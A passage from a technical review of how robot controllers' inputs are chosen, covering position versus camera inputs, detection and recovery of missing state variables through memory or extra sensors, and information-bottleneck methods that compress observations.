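w₁ × d + w₂ × 0.1d

The weights on position (w₁) and vision (w₂) both start at zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to its signal, and the visual signal is a tenth the size of the position signal, so w₂ grows a tenth as fast as w₁. Each signal is then multiplied by its weight, which makes vision's contribution a hundredth of position's. When the error reaches zero, position provides about 99% of the prediction and vision 1%. If an object then moves 10 cm and only the camera detects it, the controller adjusts by 1 mm. The visual signal contained everything the controller needed, but w₂ stopped growing once there was no error left to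 correct.

If training had changed the position weight at a hundredth of its normal speed, the two terms would have ended up equal, and the controller would have adjusted by 5 cm. Lu and colleagues' remedy, GAP, also slows learning from position. It splits each demonstration into steady movements, using changes in the hand's position, orientation and gripper opening. A second network then estimates the probability that each time step belongs to a change of movement. During the first half of training, GAP slows learning in the part of the controller that processes position, and slows it more when that probability is high. The finished controller still receives both inputs.

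| Controller | Average over eight simulated tasks | Six real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 72.6% | 76/120 |
| Images and position | 62.8% | 52/120 |
| Both, with position randomly blanked in training | 73.3% | 70/120 |
| Both, trained with GAP | 80.7% | 99/120 |

In one simulated task, a wall hides a fixed target from the camera, so position is the only direct guide. Adding position in the ordinary way still lowered success from 63.2% to 54.4%, while GAP raised it to 73.6% and random blanking to 79.2%. The position input was useful for this task, but a designer who compared only the first two controllers would have discarded it.

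To test whether GAP improves vision itself, Lu and colleagues froze the image-processing part of each network and trained a new output stage on it alone. In assembly with objects in new places, the success rate was 45% using the frozen part from the ordinary controller and 69% using the one from the GAP controller. This is the most direct evidence for crowding out, since neither output stage received position.

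GAP needs tuning, however. When Lu and colleagues varied the strength of the adjustment on the assembly task, success ranged from 70% to 96%, compared with 83% for images alone. Applying it for 90 of the 100 rounds of training, instead of 50, lowered success to 72%. Their algorithm averages the estimated probabilities over each batch of 128 training examples. This average probably changes little from one batch to the next, so part of the benefit may come from slowing learning in the position branch regardless of what the arm is doing.

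The gripper reading alone can cause errors. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) closed a real robot's gripper too early, just beside a cup. With its position input, π0 continued to the destination without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. When they replaced the input with zeros, it did so in only 17 and went back for the cup in the other 33. But the zeros also lowered its success rate in normal use from 70% to 40%. They take this drop as evidence that position carries information the images lack. However, they did not retrain π0 without the input, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar zeros.

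### Conflicting results on the same benchmark

The difference between blanking and retraining also matters for an apparent contradiction on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects. Zhao and colleagues trained π0 separately on each of four groups of LIBERO tasks, and it averaged 93.8% success with position and 94.5% without. In *Let It Be Simple*, a study of faster ways to generate robot actions, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that removing position from their controller lowered success from 85.2–99.6% to 2.0–44.0%, depending on the task group.

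In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on LIBERO by blanking the position input of already trained controllers and by training new ones without it. The table shows their results alongside those of the other two studies. The studies averaged over different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

| Study and controller | With position | Blanked after training | Trained without position |
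|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, π0 | 93.8% | | 94.5% |
| Tu and colleagues, ACT | 64.6% | 19.3% | 67.8% |
| Tu and colleagues, DP-UNet | 65.1% | 1.6% | 50.5% |
| Tu and colleagues, DP-DiT | 52.7% | 0.9% | 45.0% |
| Tu and colleagues, DP-DiT-DINO | 68.6% | | 68.0% |
| Tu and colleagues, π0.5 | 96.6% | 96.5% | |
| Chen and colleagues, small controller | 94.5% | | 24.5% (probably) |

ACT lost 45 points when Tu and colleagues blanked its position input. A version trained without that input did slightly better than the original, so the original had come to depend on an input it did not need. The two DP controllers, which are versions of Diffusion Policy, recovered much, but not all, of their loss with retraining.

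Chen and colleagues do not say outright whether they retrained their controller without position, but their other results suggest that they did. This matters because blanking the input without retraining would easily explain their low scores. Their controller without position predicted recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full one, with an error between 0.93 and 1.03 times as large. A controller that had relied on position would be unlikely to predict that well if it suddenly received zeros. An earlier version of their paper gave success rates of 0% to 0.4% without position, which looks more like the effect of blanking.

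The action format and cameras do not clearly explain the conflict either. Zhao and colleagues used relative hand movements as the actions for their controllers without position input. Chen and colleagues describe seven action coordinates, which matches LIBERO's standard format of a relative hand movement and a gripper command. Their controller used a main camera and a wrist camera. Zhao and colleagues did not have their wide-angle wrist cameras in the simulation and call the views there severely limited, so better cameras are unlikely to explain their higher score.

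The most likely explanation is that the controllers differ in how well they can work out the arm's position from images. π0 has billions of parameters and extensive earlier training on robots. Chen and colleagues removed position only from a cut-down controller with 109 million active parameters, whose image network kept four of its 27 layers. Tu and colleagues' results fit this account. DP-DiT lost 7.7 points when trained without position, but the version with DINO, a pretrained image network, lost only 0.6. Nobody has tested the explanation directly by repeating Chen and colleagues' comparison with their larger controller.

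Chen and colleagues also investigated how their controller failed. They took runs in which the controller without position had failed, saved the simulation shortly before the grasp, and restarted it from there with each controller. The full controller succeeded in 94.4% of the restarts and the one without position in 5.6%, so the situations were recoverable. The controller without position still succeeded in only 38.9% of restarts from situations that the full controller had reached in successful runs.

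In the copycat problem, low prediction error combined with failure in closed loop was a sign that the controller relied on a false cue. Here, removing an input produced the same combination, probably because small errors in judging the hand's position built up. A designer who sees this combination therefore can't tell from it alone whether a controller has one input too many or one too few.

LIBERO is also a poor test of the benefit that Zhao and colleagues found on real robots, because its standard tests largely repeat the training layouts. Chen and colleagues' small controller succeeded in 82% to 96% of trials on three of the four groups without its main camera image, which they attribute to the predictable layouts. Their larger controller, with its position input, averaged only 2.6% success on a variant of LIBERO in which objects swap places. This shows how much the controller depended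 on the layout, but they did not test a version without position on that variant, so it is unclear which input was responsible.

Other controllers depend more on their cameras. *DeRail* (2026) replaced all the images with a uniform picture, and every controller it tested fell to an average of 1.9% or less. The controllers varied widely in how much they needed live position readings.

### Choosing an input for a new arm

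The studies are easier to reconcile if the designer decides how the controller expresses its actions before deciding which form of position it should receive. Relative hand movements are the best starting point if the workspace may move. If the arm has to accept absolute targets, the controller should normally keep its position input. After that, the choice of position input depends mainly on whether the objects stay in the same place relative to the robot's base and on what the cameras can show.

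| Conditions in use | What to give the controller |
|---|---|
| The workspace moves, and the robot can measure by how much | Position relative to the workspace |
| The workspace moves, but each task starts from the same place relative to the objects | Position relative to the start, for straight rails |
| The workspace moves by an unknown amount, and the wrist cameras show the hand and target throughout | Images only, with relative hand movements |
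| The workspace moves by an unknown amount, and the cameras miss part of the task | Images and position, with GAP or random blanking in training |
| The workspace never moves | Whichever version does better in closed loop |

The second row is the least certain because it is based on one task and one robot. The fourth is a compromise, since GAP kept the benefit of position in Lu and colleagues' tests, but they always started the gripper from the same place. Better cameras would be preferable if the designer can add them.

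A designer can also use position during training without giving it to the finished controller. Tu and colleagues first trained image-only controllers to predict the arm's position as a side task. ACT's score fell from 67.8% to 65.1%, while DP-DiT's rose from 45.0% to 48.7%. They then trained a controller to predict the positions of both the hand and the object, using extra simulated images from many angles, and average success from new camera angles rose from 37.4% to 78.4%. A controller that has to locate both cannot reduce its training error by tracking the arm alone.

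The closed-loop comparison between controllers trained with and without position should include runs with the table or the robot moved by several centimetres. In the pen task, a few trials at a new table height would have shown a difference between the two controllers that would not have appeared in the training layout.

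## Detecting and restoring a missing variable

Removing inputs does not help a controller that is missing one it needs. A designer can test for a missing variable and sometimes recover it from earlier observations or a second sensor, but both methods of recovery bring back some of the problems that a small set of inputs was meant to avoid.

### Two places that look the same

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging dock in the middle square of a three-square corridor that runs from west to east. It starts at either end equally often, facing north. The two end squares look identical, but the robot has to turn right at the west end and left at the east end. If it turns the wrong way, it bumps into the end wall, stays in its square and faces north again. Researchers call different states aliased when they produce the same observation, as the two end squares do here.

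| Controller | Moves from the west end | Moves from the east end |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns right | 1 | never arrives |
| Turns left or right at random | 2 on average | 2 on average |
| Remembers whether it has already tried turning right | 1 | 2 |
| Knows its position | 1 | 1 |

The third controller needs one bit of memory. It turns right first, and if it still observes an end square, it turns left. A bit that recorded which end the robot entered by would work as well as knowing the position.

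Randomness helps even when one start is much more common than the other. If nine runs in ten start at the west end, the best controller without memory turns right 75% of the time and needs 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 moves on average. A controller that always turns right gets stuck in the other tenth of runs.

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) used an even smaller example to prove how bad aliasing can be. It has two actions and two states that look alike. In each state, one action earns R and moves to the other state, while the other earns −R and changes nothing. The action that earns R is different in each state.

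With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a controller that knows the state earns 1 at every step, for a total of 10. A fixed rule earns at most 1 on the first step and then −1 on every later step, for a total of at most 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing at random earns 0 on average. Alternating between the two actions earns at least −1 + 9 = 8, because only the first action can be wrong. These totals are proportional to R, so confusing just two states can reduce the total reward by any amount. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect, in general, that performance will degrade gracefully as more of the state is hidden.

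A controller that has to alternate between actions needs its previous action as an input. The same input led the behavior-cloned car not to brake, so the previous action can be either a false cue or the missing variable, depending on the task.

Many tasks are easier than this one. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, which gives controllers a writable memory, notes that controllers without memory often perform fairly well under partial observability, although finding the best memoryless controller is NP-hard.

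### Testing for an omission

As with merged states, one check is whether earlier observations improve a prediction of what comes next. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into a score. A flexible model first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two simpler models then try to predict the errors that remain. One receives only the current observation and action, and the other also receives the two previous pairs. If their mean squared errors are E₁ and E₂, the score is

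(E₁ − E₂) / E₁

with negative values set to zero. If history reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.35, for example, the score is 0.3.

Mysore checked the score by adding noise that partly carries over from one step to the next, so that earlier observations contain information about the current noise. The score should rise with the amount of carry-over. Across 16 combinations of simulated task and training method, it rose reliably in seven and fell in eight. The failures occurred mainly in tasks with few inputs, where the flexible first model had already fitted the pattern that the second stage should have found. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. In a pole-balancing task, the score correctly detected partial observability, and switching to a controller with history recovered all the lost performance.

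History can raise a prediction score without helping the controller do its task. If a robot's microphone picks up music, for example, earlier notes help predict the next one, but the robot does not need them to find its dock. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, therefore counts hidden information as relevant only if the decisions of controllers with memory depend on the history and these controllers earn more reward than controllers without memory under matched training.

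*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) introduces the lambda discrepancy, a measure for detecting missing variables that affect the reward. It compares two estimates of the total reward that will follow an observation. One adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which is valid only if that observation contains everything relevant. The other averages the total rewards that actually followed.

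Suppose a robot passes through a red or a blue door equally often, and both lead into corridors that look the same. The corridor behind the red door ends in a reward of 2, and the one behind the blue door ends in no reward. Singh and colleagues use an example with this structure, which they credit to Sutton. Averaging the actual totals gives the red door a value of 2 and the blue door a value of 0. The step-by-step method first gives the corridor a value of 1, the average of its two outcomes. It then gives both doors a value of 1, because both lead to the same observation, "corridor". The two methods disagree by 1 at each door, which shows that the corridor observation is missing relevant information, in this case which door the robot came through.

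A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture of the two methods. An estimate that uses n actual rewards before relying on an estimated value gets the weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. At λ = 0 all the weight is on one-step estimates, and at λ = 1 the method uses complete totals. The discrepancy between two settings λ₁ and λ₂ is

Λ = √ E[(Q₁(o, a) − Q₂(o, a))²]

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimated totals for taking action a after observation o, and E averages over the pairs that the controller encounters. In the example, the squared difference is 1 at the door and 0 in the corridor, so Λ = √0.5, or about 0.71.

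Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy Λ is zero whenever each observation comes from only one state. They also prove that if any controller produces a discrepancy in a task, almost all controllers do, so the designer does not have to search for one that does. However, Λ can be zero even when a variable is missing. In one such task, a controller observes two colours in turn and then has to go up if they match and down if they do not. Neither colour alone favours either direction, so every observation has an average total of zero and the two methods agree. Adding one bit of memory with random contents almost always makes them disagree.

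Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy as a training signal. Their controllers, which had memory and were trained to reduce the discrepancy, did better than ordinary controllers with memory on four hard tasks, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man. But the proofs assume both estimates have settled, which is not true early in training. The method also needs a reward and cannot detect a variable missing from the reward itself.

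Neither score can detect a missing variable if the past contains no information about it. Suppose a delivery robot has one chance at each door to push or take a detour, and each door is locked at random, independently of the others. The right action depends on whether the door is locked, which the robot cannot predict from earlier doors. Both scores would be zero, and adding memory would not help. Designers can find such an omission by comparing a controller trained with the suspected variable to one trained without it, ideally in a simulator, where every variable is available.

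### What history costs

Most missing variables leave traces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a robot whose camera images look identical at different speeds. Adding recent images, a velocity estimate or a learned memory can restore the missing information.

The drawback is that histories vary far more than single observations. If a robot can encounter four distinct observations at each step, there are up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible ten-step histories. Demonstrations cover a tiny fraction of these, and one clumsy grasp can lead to a history that no expert produced. A controller trained by cloning also has more chances to learn false cues, such as past actions.

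*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a real two-armed robot. All four tasks need memory. In one, the robot searches six drawers for a key, so it has to remember which ones it has opened. In another, it has to put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button.

| Task | Current observation | Plain history | History, also predicting past actions | Key frames |
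|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swapping mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

On average, the robot did slightly worse with plain history than with no history, even though plain history contained the missing information. Without history, it failed by opening the same drawer again and again or by pressing the button after one handful. With plain history, it instead missed grasps, stalled, and sometimes moved as if dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty.

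Training a controller to remember the relevant information did not solve the problem either. In a simulated task where a robot had to enter a seven-digit code, Mark and colleagues also trained the controller to predict how many buttons it had pressed. This improved accuracy on unseen expert recordings, but on the controller's own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and success at entering the code fell from 55.5% to 19%. The controller had apparently learned to count in a way that worked only for histories like the expert's.

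More data can make up for this. In the mug task, plain history caught up with key frames once there were enough demonstrations, although the first few added made it worse. Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Workspace Models*, where they trained controllers to move to one of two goals after a signal that appeared once, at a random moment. The success rate fell as the required history grew longer, and seemed to level off below 100% even as they added demonstrations.

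### Keeping only the useful part of the past

The key frames in the table are the few past images that show an important event. About once a second, Mark and colleagues ask a vision-language model whether a given event, such as a drawer opening, has occurred. They keep only the first image of each event. If four observations are possible and the controller keeps three key frames, there are only 4³ = 64 possible histories, however long the task lasts. The controller then receives nearly the same input in a run with two failed grasps as in a run with none.

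This depends on choosing the right events and detecting them reliably. The vision-language model sometimes counted a handful of marshmallows when the robot had dropped nothing, so the robot pressed the button too soon. The model also took three to five seconds to answer, which was occasionally too slow for the mug task. When Mark and colleagues supplied the right key frame for that task directly, success rose from 60% to 70%.

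Another approach is to keep the whole history but block it when the controller does not need it. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Memory Policy*, do this with a gate, a small network that turns access to the history on or off at each decision. They train it in four steps:

1. Train one controller with history and one without.
2. Compare their prediction errors at each moment of demonstrations that neither trained on.
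3. Mark the moments when the error without history is more than ten times the error with it, and train the gate to recognise them from the current observation.
4. Freeze the gate and train the final controller with it.

The held-out demonstrations are essential. When Gao and colleagues trained the gate together with the controller, the gate increasingly stayed open, because extra history nearly always reduces the error on training data. Penalising an open gate improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others.

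On the tasks that need memory, the gated controller improved average success by 30.1% over controllers that take a long history as input. Even on these tasks, the gate was mostly closed. It blocked the history 73% of the time in a task where the robot has to return a cube to a bin of the same colour as the one it came from, and 58% of the time in a task where the robot learns from earlier attempts how hard to push a sliding cube.

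Three other tasks, such as hanging up a tool, need no memory. On these, an ungated controller with 120 steps of history did significantly worse than one with 16 steps or none. The gate stayed closed almost throughout, and the gated controller remained competitive with the one without history. So history can be available without doing much harm if the controller receives it only when it improves predictions on new data.

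The gate's preliminary steps took 15.6 hours of computing on the pushing task, and the final controller took another 31.2 hours. Gao and colleagues recommend trying plain history first and adding a gate only if the controller shows signs of overfitting.

*Workspace Models* moves the selection of memories into training. Vision-language models mark the important parts of past and present images in the demonstrations. One network then learns to summarise the history as a short list of numbers from which another network can reconstruct the marked parts. The finished controller receives these summaries and the robot's proprioception, and doesn't need a vision-language model. On three simulated tasks and one real one, all of which need memory, it averaged 91.5% success, against 66.8% for a key-frame controller. Planning the next movements took 49 milliseconds, against 200 for the key-frame controller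 and 41 for a controller with almost no history. Dashora and colleagues tested their own version of the key-frame method rather than Mark and colleagues' system, so the gap may not be exactly the same for that system.

They also sorted the failures in simulation into memory failures, where the robot skilfully did the wrong thing, and control failures, where it tried to do the right thing but executed it poorly. In a task where the robot had to find a bar's balance point and lift it level, 88% of the failures without history were memory failures. With plain history or key frames, all of the failures were control failures. The distinction is useful to a designer because memory failures suggest a missing variable, while control failures suggest that the added history is interfering. It is not infallible, since in a task that required counting five cubes, every method's failures were memory failures,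 even for the methods that had a history.

### Recovering the state from past rewards

A history can sometimes replace the ordinary observations altogether. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that receive only their past rewards and actions. Suppose such a controller has to find a goal on a flat surface, and the reward gives the distance to the goal but not the direction. The goal is 3 metres east and 4 metres north, so the distance is 5 metres. After the controller moves 1 metre east, the squared distance falls from 25 to 20. This means the goal is 3 metres east of the starting point, but it could still be 4 metres north or south. The controller then moves 1 metre north and the squared distance falls to 13, so the goal must be to the north.

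The general result behind this is Takens' embedding theorem. It implies that a history of K readings of a single number can in principle reveal a state with D dimensions if

K ≥ 2D + 1

and the number varies smoothly enough with the state. That means five readings for two dimensions and 13 for six. The flat-surface example needs only three because the controller knows exactly how distance works. Byrd and colleagues tested the idea on finding a goal in one to six dimensions, with scores as a percentage of the best possible reward:

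| Dimensions | Readings required, 2D + 1 | Controller with the full state | Controller with past rewards and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 7 | 99.5% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 9 | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 11 | 99.1% | 86.0% |
| 6 | 13 | 99.1% | 57.2% |

The history length was the same in every row, which probably explains part of the fall. Another part comes from exploration, because the controller has to use some of its moves to find out where it is. Byrd and colleagues expect the time this takes to grow almost exponentially with the number of dimensions. The reward also has to be informative everywhere, because a reward given only at the goal would give the controller no information until it got there.

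On harder tasks, the reward-only controllers reached 66% of the full-state controller's performance at balancing a pole and 70% at driving a simulated car, but they were almost unaffected by changes in appearance. The driving controller worked without retraining when the scene changed from a flat map to a three-dimensional view.

This input is about as small as a controller can have, but it is not always easy to measure. In the driving task, the reward depends on the car's distance from the next waypoint and its heading relative to the track. The controller's input is simple only because another part of the system measures both while the car is driving and processes the position first.

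### Keeping a second source of information

History does not help much if the sensor fails. The usual protection is a second sensor that provides some of the same information, but its value depends on how the controller uses it. Suppose each of two sensors fails on 1% of days, independently. A controller that can work with either one loses both on 0.01% of days. A controller that needs both is missing at least one on 1.99% of days, which is worse than the 1% for a single sensor. Shared causes of failure, such as fog or a power cut, would raise the 0.01% figure.

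Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested whether a robot arm's position readings can make up for camera faults. They trained versions of π0.5 with and without position input and ran each 150 times per condition on a group of simulated LIBERO tasks. The robot had one camera overlooking the scene and one on its wrist.

| Condition | With position | Without position |
|---|---|---|
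| Both cameras working | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| Scene camera black from the start | 23.3% | 12.7% |
| Wrist camera black from the start | 21.3% | 0% |
| Wrist camera black after the gripper closes | 77.3% | 20.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen from the start | 0% | 0.7% |
| Arm links and gripper palm invisible to the scene camera | 63.3% | 18.7% |
| Objects invisible to the wrist camera | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The first row matters most for choosing inputs. With both cameras working, position readings made almost no difference, so a designer looking for the smallest adequate set would remove them. But when parts of the robot disappeared from the scene camera's view, position readings raised success from 18.7% to 63.3%. These readings show where the arm is but not where the objects are, which explains why they didn't help in the last row.

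A frozen camera image did more damage than a black one. When the image freezes, the controller keeps responding to a scene that no longer exists, and its movements become more extreme as the image gets older. With π0.5, the robot disturbed other objects in 42.7% of runs when the wrist camera was frozen from the start, compared with 5.3% when the camera went black.

Results were similar on a real arm when the scene camera's image was black. π0.5 put a block into a bowl in nine of ten trials with position input and in none without it. When the wrist camera failed, neither version succeeded.

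Training can teach a controller to use its remaining inputs when one fails. When Suh and colleagues replaced a camera's image with a black one in 20% of the training examples, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 53% with a frozen scene camera and from 0% to 30% with a frozen wrist camera. However, in versions without position input, the same kind of training increased unwanted contact when the wrist camera froze.

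The input that prevented the pen controller from adapting to a new table height can therefore keep a controller working when a camera fails. A designer has to decide whether a new table height or a camera failure is more likely, or train the controller to handle both.

### Learning when to distrust vision

Cameras let a walking robot prepare for a step before touching it, but tall grass looks solid and snow can leave the robot's map of the ground empty. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained an ANYmal robot to use vision when it is reliable and to rely on proprioception otherwise.

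A teacher controller was first trained in simulation with perfect knowledge of the terrain. A student controller with a memory then learned to imitate the teacher, using proprioception and a map with deliberate noise, errors and gaps. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain from these inputs, which it could do well only by working out how well the map matched what the legs encountered. For example, when the real robot stepped onto a foam block that looked solid, its internal estimate of the ground changed as the foot sank.

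An earlier controller without vision began to fail at steps 20 cm high, while the new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. The new controller also walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. The two controllers differed in their training as well as their inputs, so vision may not account for the whole improvement. The robot finished a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people.

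Later robots use vision more ambitiously. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that crosses stairs, hurdles, gaps and fallen branches with a single controller, and briefly reaches 6 metres per second when jumping down. At that speed it covers 60 cm in a tenth of a second, so it has little time to discover by touch that the map is wrong.

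For robot arms, Suh and colleagues point to ActFovea, a 2026 method that works on a finished controller without retraining it. It checks whether the images, the arm's measured state and the commanded actions are consistent, and makes the robot fail safely if the camera is replaying old images. This check requires a measurement of the arm that does not come from the camera, which is a reason to keep the position sensor connected even when the controller does better without it.

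## Letting the learner compress its own inputs

A designer who isn't sure which inputs matter can supply all of them and let the learner learn what to discard. This avoids leaving out a needed variable at the start, but it only works if the learner can find the useful inputs and the training signal doesn't make it discard something the task requires.

### Finding useful inputs among noise

In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) added inputs of pure random noise to four simulated walking or running robots. If a fraction f of the inputs is noise, a robot with d real inputs receives d/(1 − f) in total. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 real inputs, receives 170 inputs at 90% noise and 1,700 at 99%. A simulated humanoid with 376 real inputs receives 3,760 and 37,600 at the same noise levels.

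A neural network can in principle learn to give every noise input a weight of zero, but two standard reinforcement learning methods, SAC and TD3, could not learn a decent controller for the humanoid within a million steps when 90% of the inputs were noise. They failed on the other three robots at 98%.

The remedy changes only the first layer of the network. Each input starts with connections to about 51 of the layer's 256 units, chosen at random. Every 1,000 steps, the method removes the weakest 5% of the connections and adds the same number in random places. Connections to useful inputs tend to grow stronger and survive, so these inputs gradually gain more connections. With this layer, the humanoid did about as well at 90% noise as the standard methods do without noise, as did the other robots at up to 98%. The method also recovered when Grooten and colleagues shuffled all the inputs partway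 through training.

These distractors were easy in one respect, because every noise value arrived as a separate input. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), Luo, Ni and colleagues tested 370 combinations of task and noise. Changing the number of noise inputs made little difference in their tasks, but mixing the real inputs with the noise through a random projection made learning much harder. Cutting connections can't separate the real information from the noise when each input contains both.

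In the image experiments, greyscale background videos added little difficulty, but fresh random noise on the pixels remained a challenge. Most earlier studies of distractors used greyscale videos, so their results may overstate how well the methods filter out irrelevant information.

### Putting a price on bits

A more general approach is to charge the controller for the information it uses. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the observation X into a code Z, and the decision stage receives only Z. Mutual information measures how many bits the code carries about the observation:

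I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) log₂ [p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z))]

It is zero if the code is independent of the observation. An information bottleneck trains the encoder and the decision stage together to maximise

expected reward − λ × I(X; Z)

where λ is the price of one bit.

Suppose a heater's controller receives as input which of four temperature bands the room is in, two cold and two warm, and whether the walls are white or blue. All eight combinations are equally likely. The controller gets a reward of 1 each time it heats in a cold band or stays off in a warm one.

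| Code | Bits | Reward | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band and wall colour | 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Band | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Cold or warm | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Cold or warm, wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the best code in the table is "cold or warm", which is the minimal representation for this task. At 0.3, the unreliable version scores higher because using fewer bits reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward.

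If the error rate can take any value, the best one in this example is 1/(1 + 2^(1/λ)), which is about 0.1% at λ = 0.1 and 9% at λ = 0.3. It is never zero, so the bottleneck always discards a little of what the task needs along with what it doesn't need. The designer has to set λ low enough that this loss doesn't matter.

With camera images, the sum is far too large to compute. Training instead uses an upper bound, the average of log₂ [p(z | x) / m(z)], where m(z) is a guess at how likely each code is before the observation arrives. The bound holds for any guess, but a better guess brings it closer to the true number of bits.

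### Paying only for surprises

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, improved the guess. Earlier bottlenecks for control compressed each observation separately and used the same guess every time. *Robust Predictable Control*, or RPC, trains a model to predict the next code from the current code and action, and uses that prediction as the guess. The reward for each step becomes

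r + λ [log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)]

Here φ(z′ | s′) is the probability that the encoder produces code z′ in the next state s′, and m(z′ | z, a) is the probability that the model assigned to that code in advance. Together, the two terms penalize the part of the code that the model could not predict. If the encoder always produces the same code for the same state, the penalty is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the model's probability for that code.

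The controller can reduce this penalty by changing its behavior. Suppose a car follows another closely, and the next code is equally likely to be any of four, depending on what the driver in front does. Each step then uses 2 bits. From further back, the next code is almost fully predictable, so each step uses close to zero bits. If following closely earns a reward of 1.1 per step and staying back earns 1.0, a penalty of 0.1 per bit lowers the first to 0.9 and leaves the second at about 1.0, so the controller learns to stay back.

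Eysenbach and colleagues observed this behaviour in two simulated driving tasks. Compressed controllers overtook fewer cars and left longer gaps. They used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and mostly avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind. A designer would probably welcome this in a car, but a search robot that avoided unpredictable places would be less useful.

Prediction also lets a controller perform better with the same number of bits. A simulated two-legged walker limited to 0.3 bits per observation scored 3,562 with RPC, 1,978 with a bottleneck that had memory, and about 530 with bottlenecks that treated each observation separately.

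The robustness tests changed the conditions after training. When observations went missing at random, RPC filled the gaps with its model's predictions. It performed no better than the other methods when every observation arrived, but outperformed them when a larger share was missing. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, compressed controllers also coped better with heavier body parts, less friction and deliberately harmful disturbances than an uncompressed one did. The disturbances flipped the robot over when its controller used three or more bits per observation, but not when it used fewer.

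Unlike the quadruped study by Yu and colleagues, these tests show a gain in robustness. However, the robots kept all their sensors, and the gain came from using fewer bits. Some of the gain may come from the calmer behaviour that compression encourages, rather than from ignoring irrelevant details.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that a controller acting only on its model's predictions earns at most R√(C/2) less reward than one that observes normally, where R is the largest possible reward and C is the information used per episode. At C = 0.02 the loss is at most 10% of R, but at C = 2 the bound equals R and guarantees nothing. A controller that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches C = 2 within about ten steps, so the theorem supports the direction of the results more than their size.

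The main drawback is that controllers that use few bits often get less reward in the conditions they were trained for. Penalizing bits may also discourage exploration, since the most informative situations can be the hardest to compress.

### Predicting the reward and the next code

A bottleneck limits how much information the code carries, but the reward alone may be too weak a signal to teach an encoder which information to keep. Many methods therefore add a second training signal, often from predicting the next reward and the next code given the current code and action. A code that perfectly predicts both satisfies the model irrelevance criterion, so it is sufficient for the task.

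However, this signal doesn't force the encoder to discard anything. A code that also tracks slow-moving clouds can pass both tests, because the clouds are predictable too.

The opposite failure is a code that keeps no information. If the encoder outputs zero for every observation, the next code is always zero and the prediction is perfect. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, explain two protections. One is to combine the prediction with a task that can't be done from a constant code, such as predicting rewards. The other is to treat the next code as a fixed target, so that training adjusts only the prediction to make the two match. They prove that the fixed target prevents collapse under certain linear assumptions.

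A subtler problem is that training can weaken the signal from random events. Suppose someone opens a window at random half the time, and one number in the code is 1 when it is open and 0 when it is shut. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. If training can also adjust the target, the encoder can cut the error to 0.0025 by recording an open window as 0.1 instead of 1. The information is still there, but the signal is ten times weaker, and the decision stage may learn to rely on it too little. Fixing the target removes this incentive, but minimizing the squared error then guarantees only that the model predicts the average next code correctly.

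### Objectives that discard what control needs

Some popular training signals use no reward, so that one encoder can serve many tasks. *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* (Rakelly, 2022) tests whether such signals keep enough information to find the best controller for any reward.

| What training maximises | Always sufficient? | Main weakness |
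|---|---|---|
| Information that the code and action give about the next code | Yes | Keeps everything predictable, including objects far from the road |
| Information that the present and a later code give about the action | No | Can drop whatever the actions do not influence |
| Information that the code gives about the next code, ignoring the action | No | Can merge places that need different actions |

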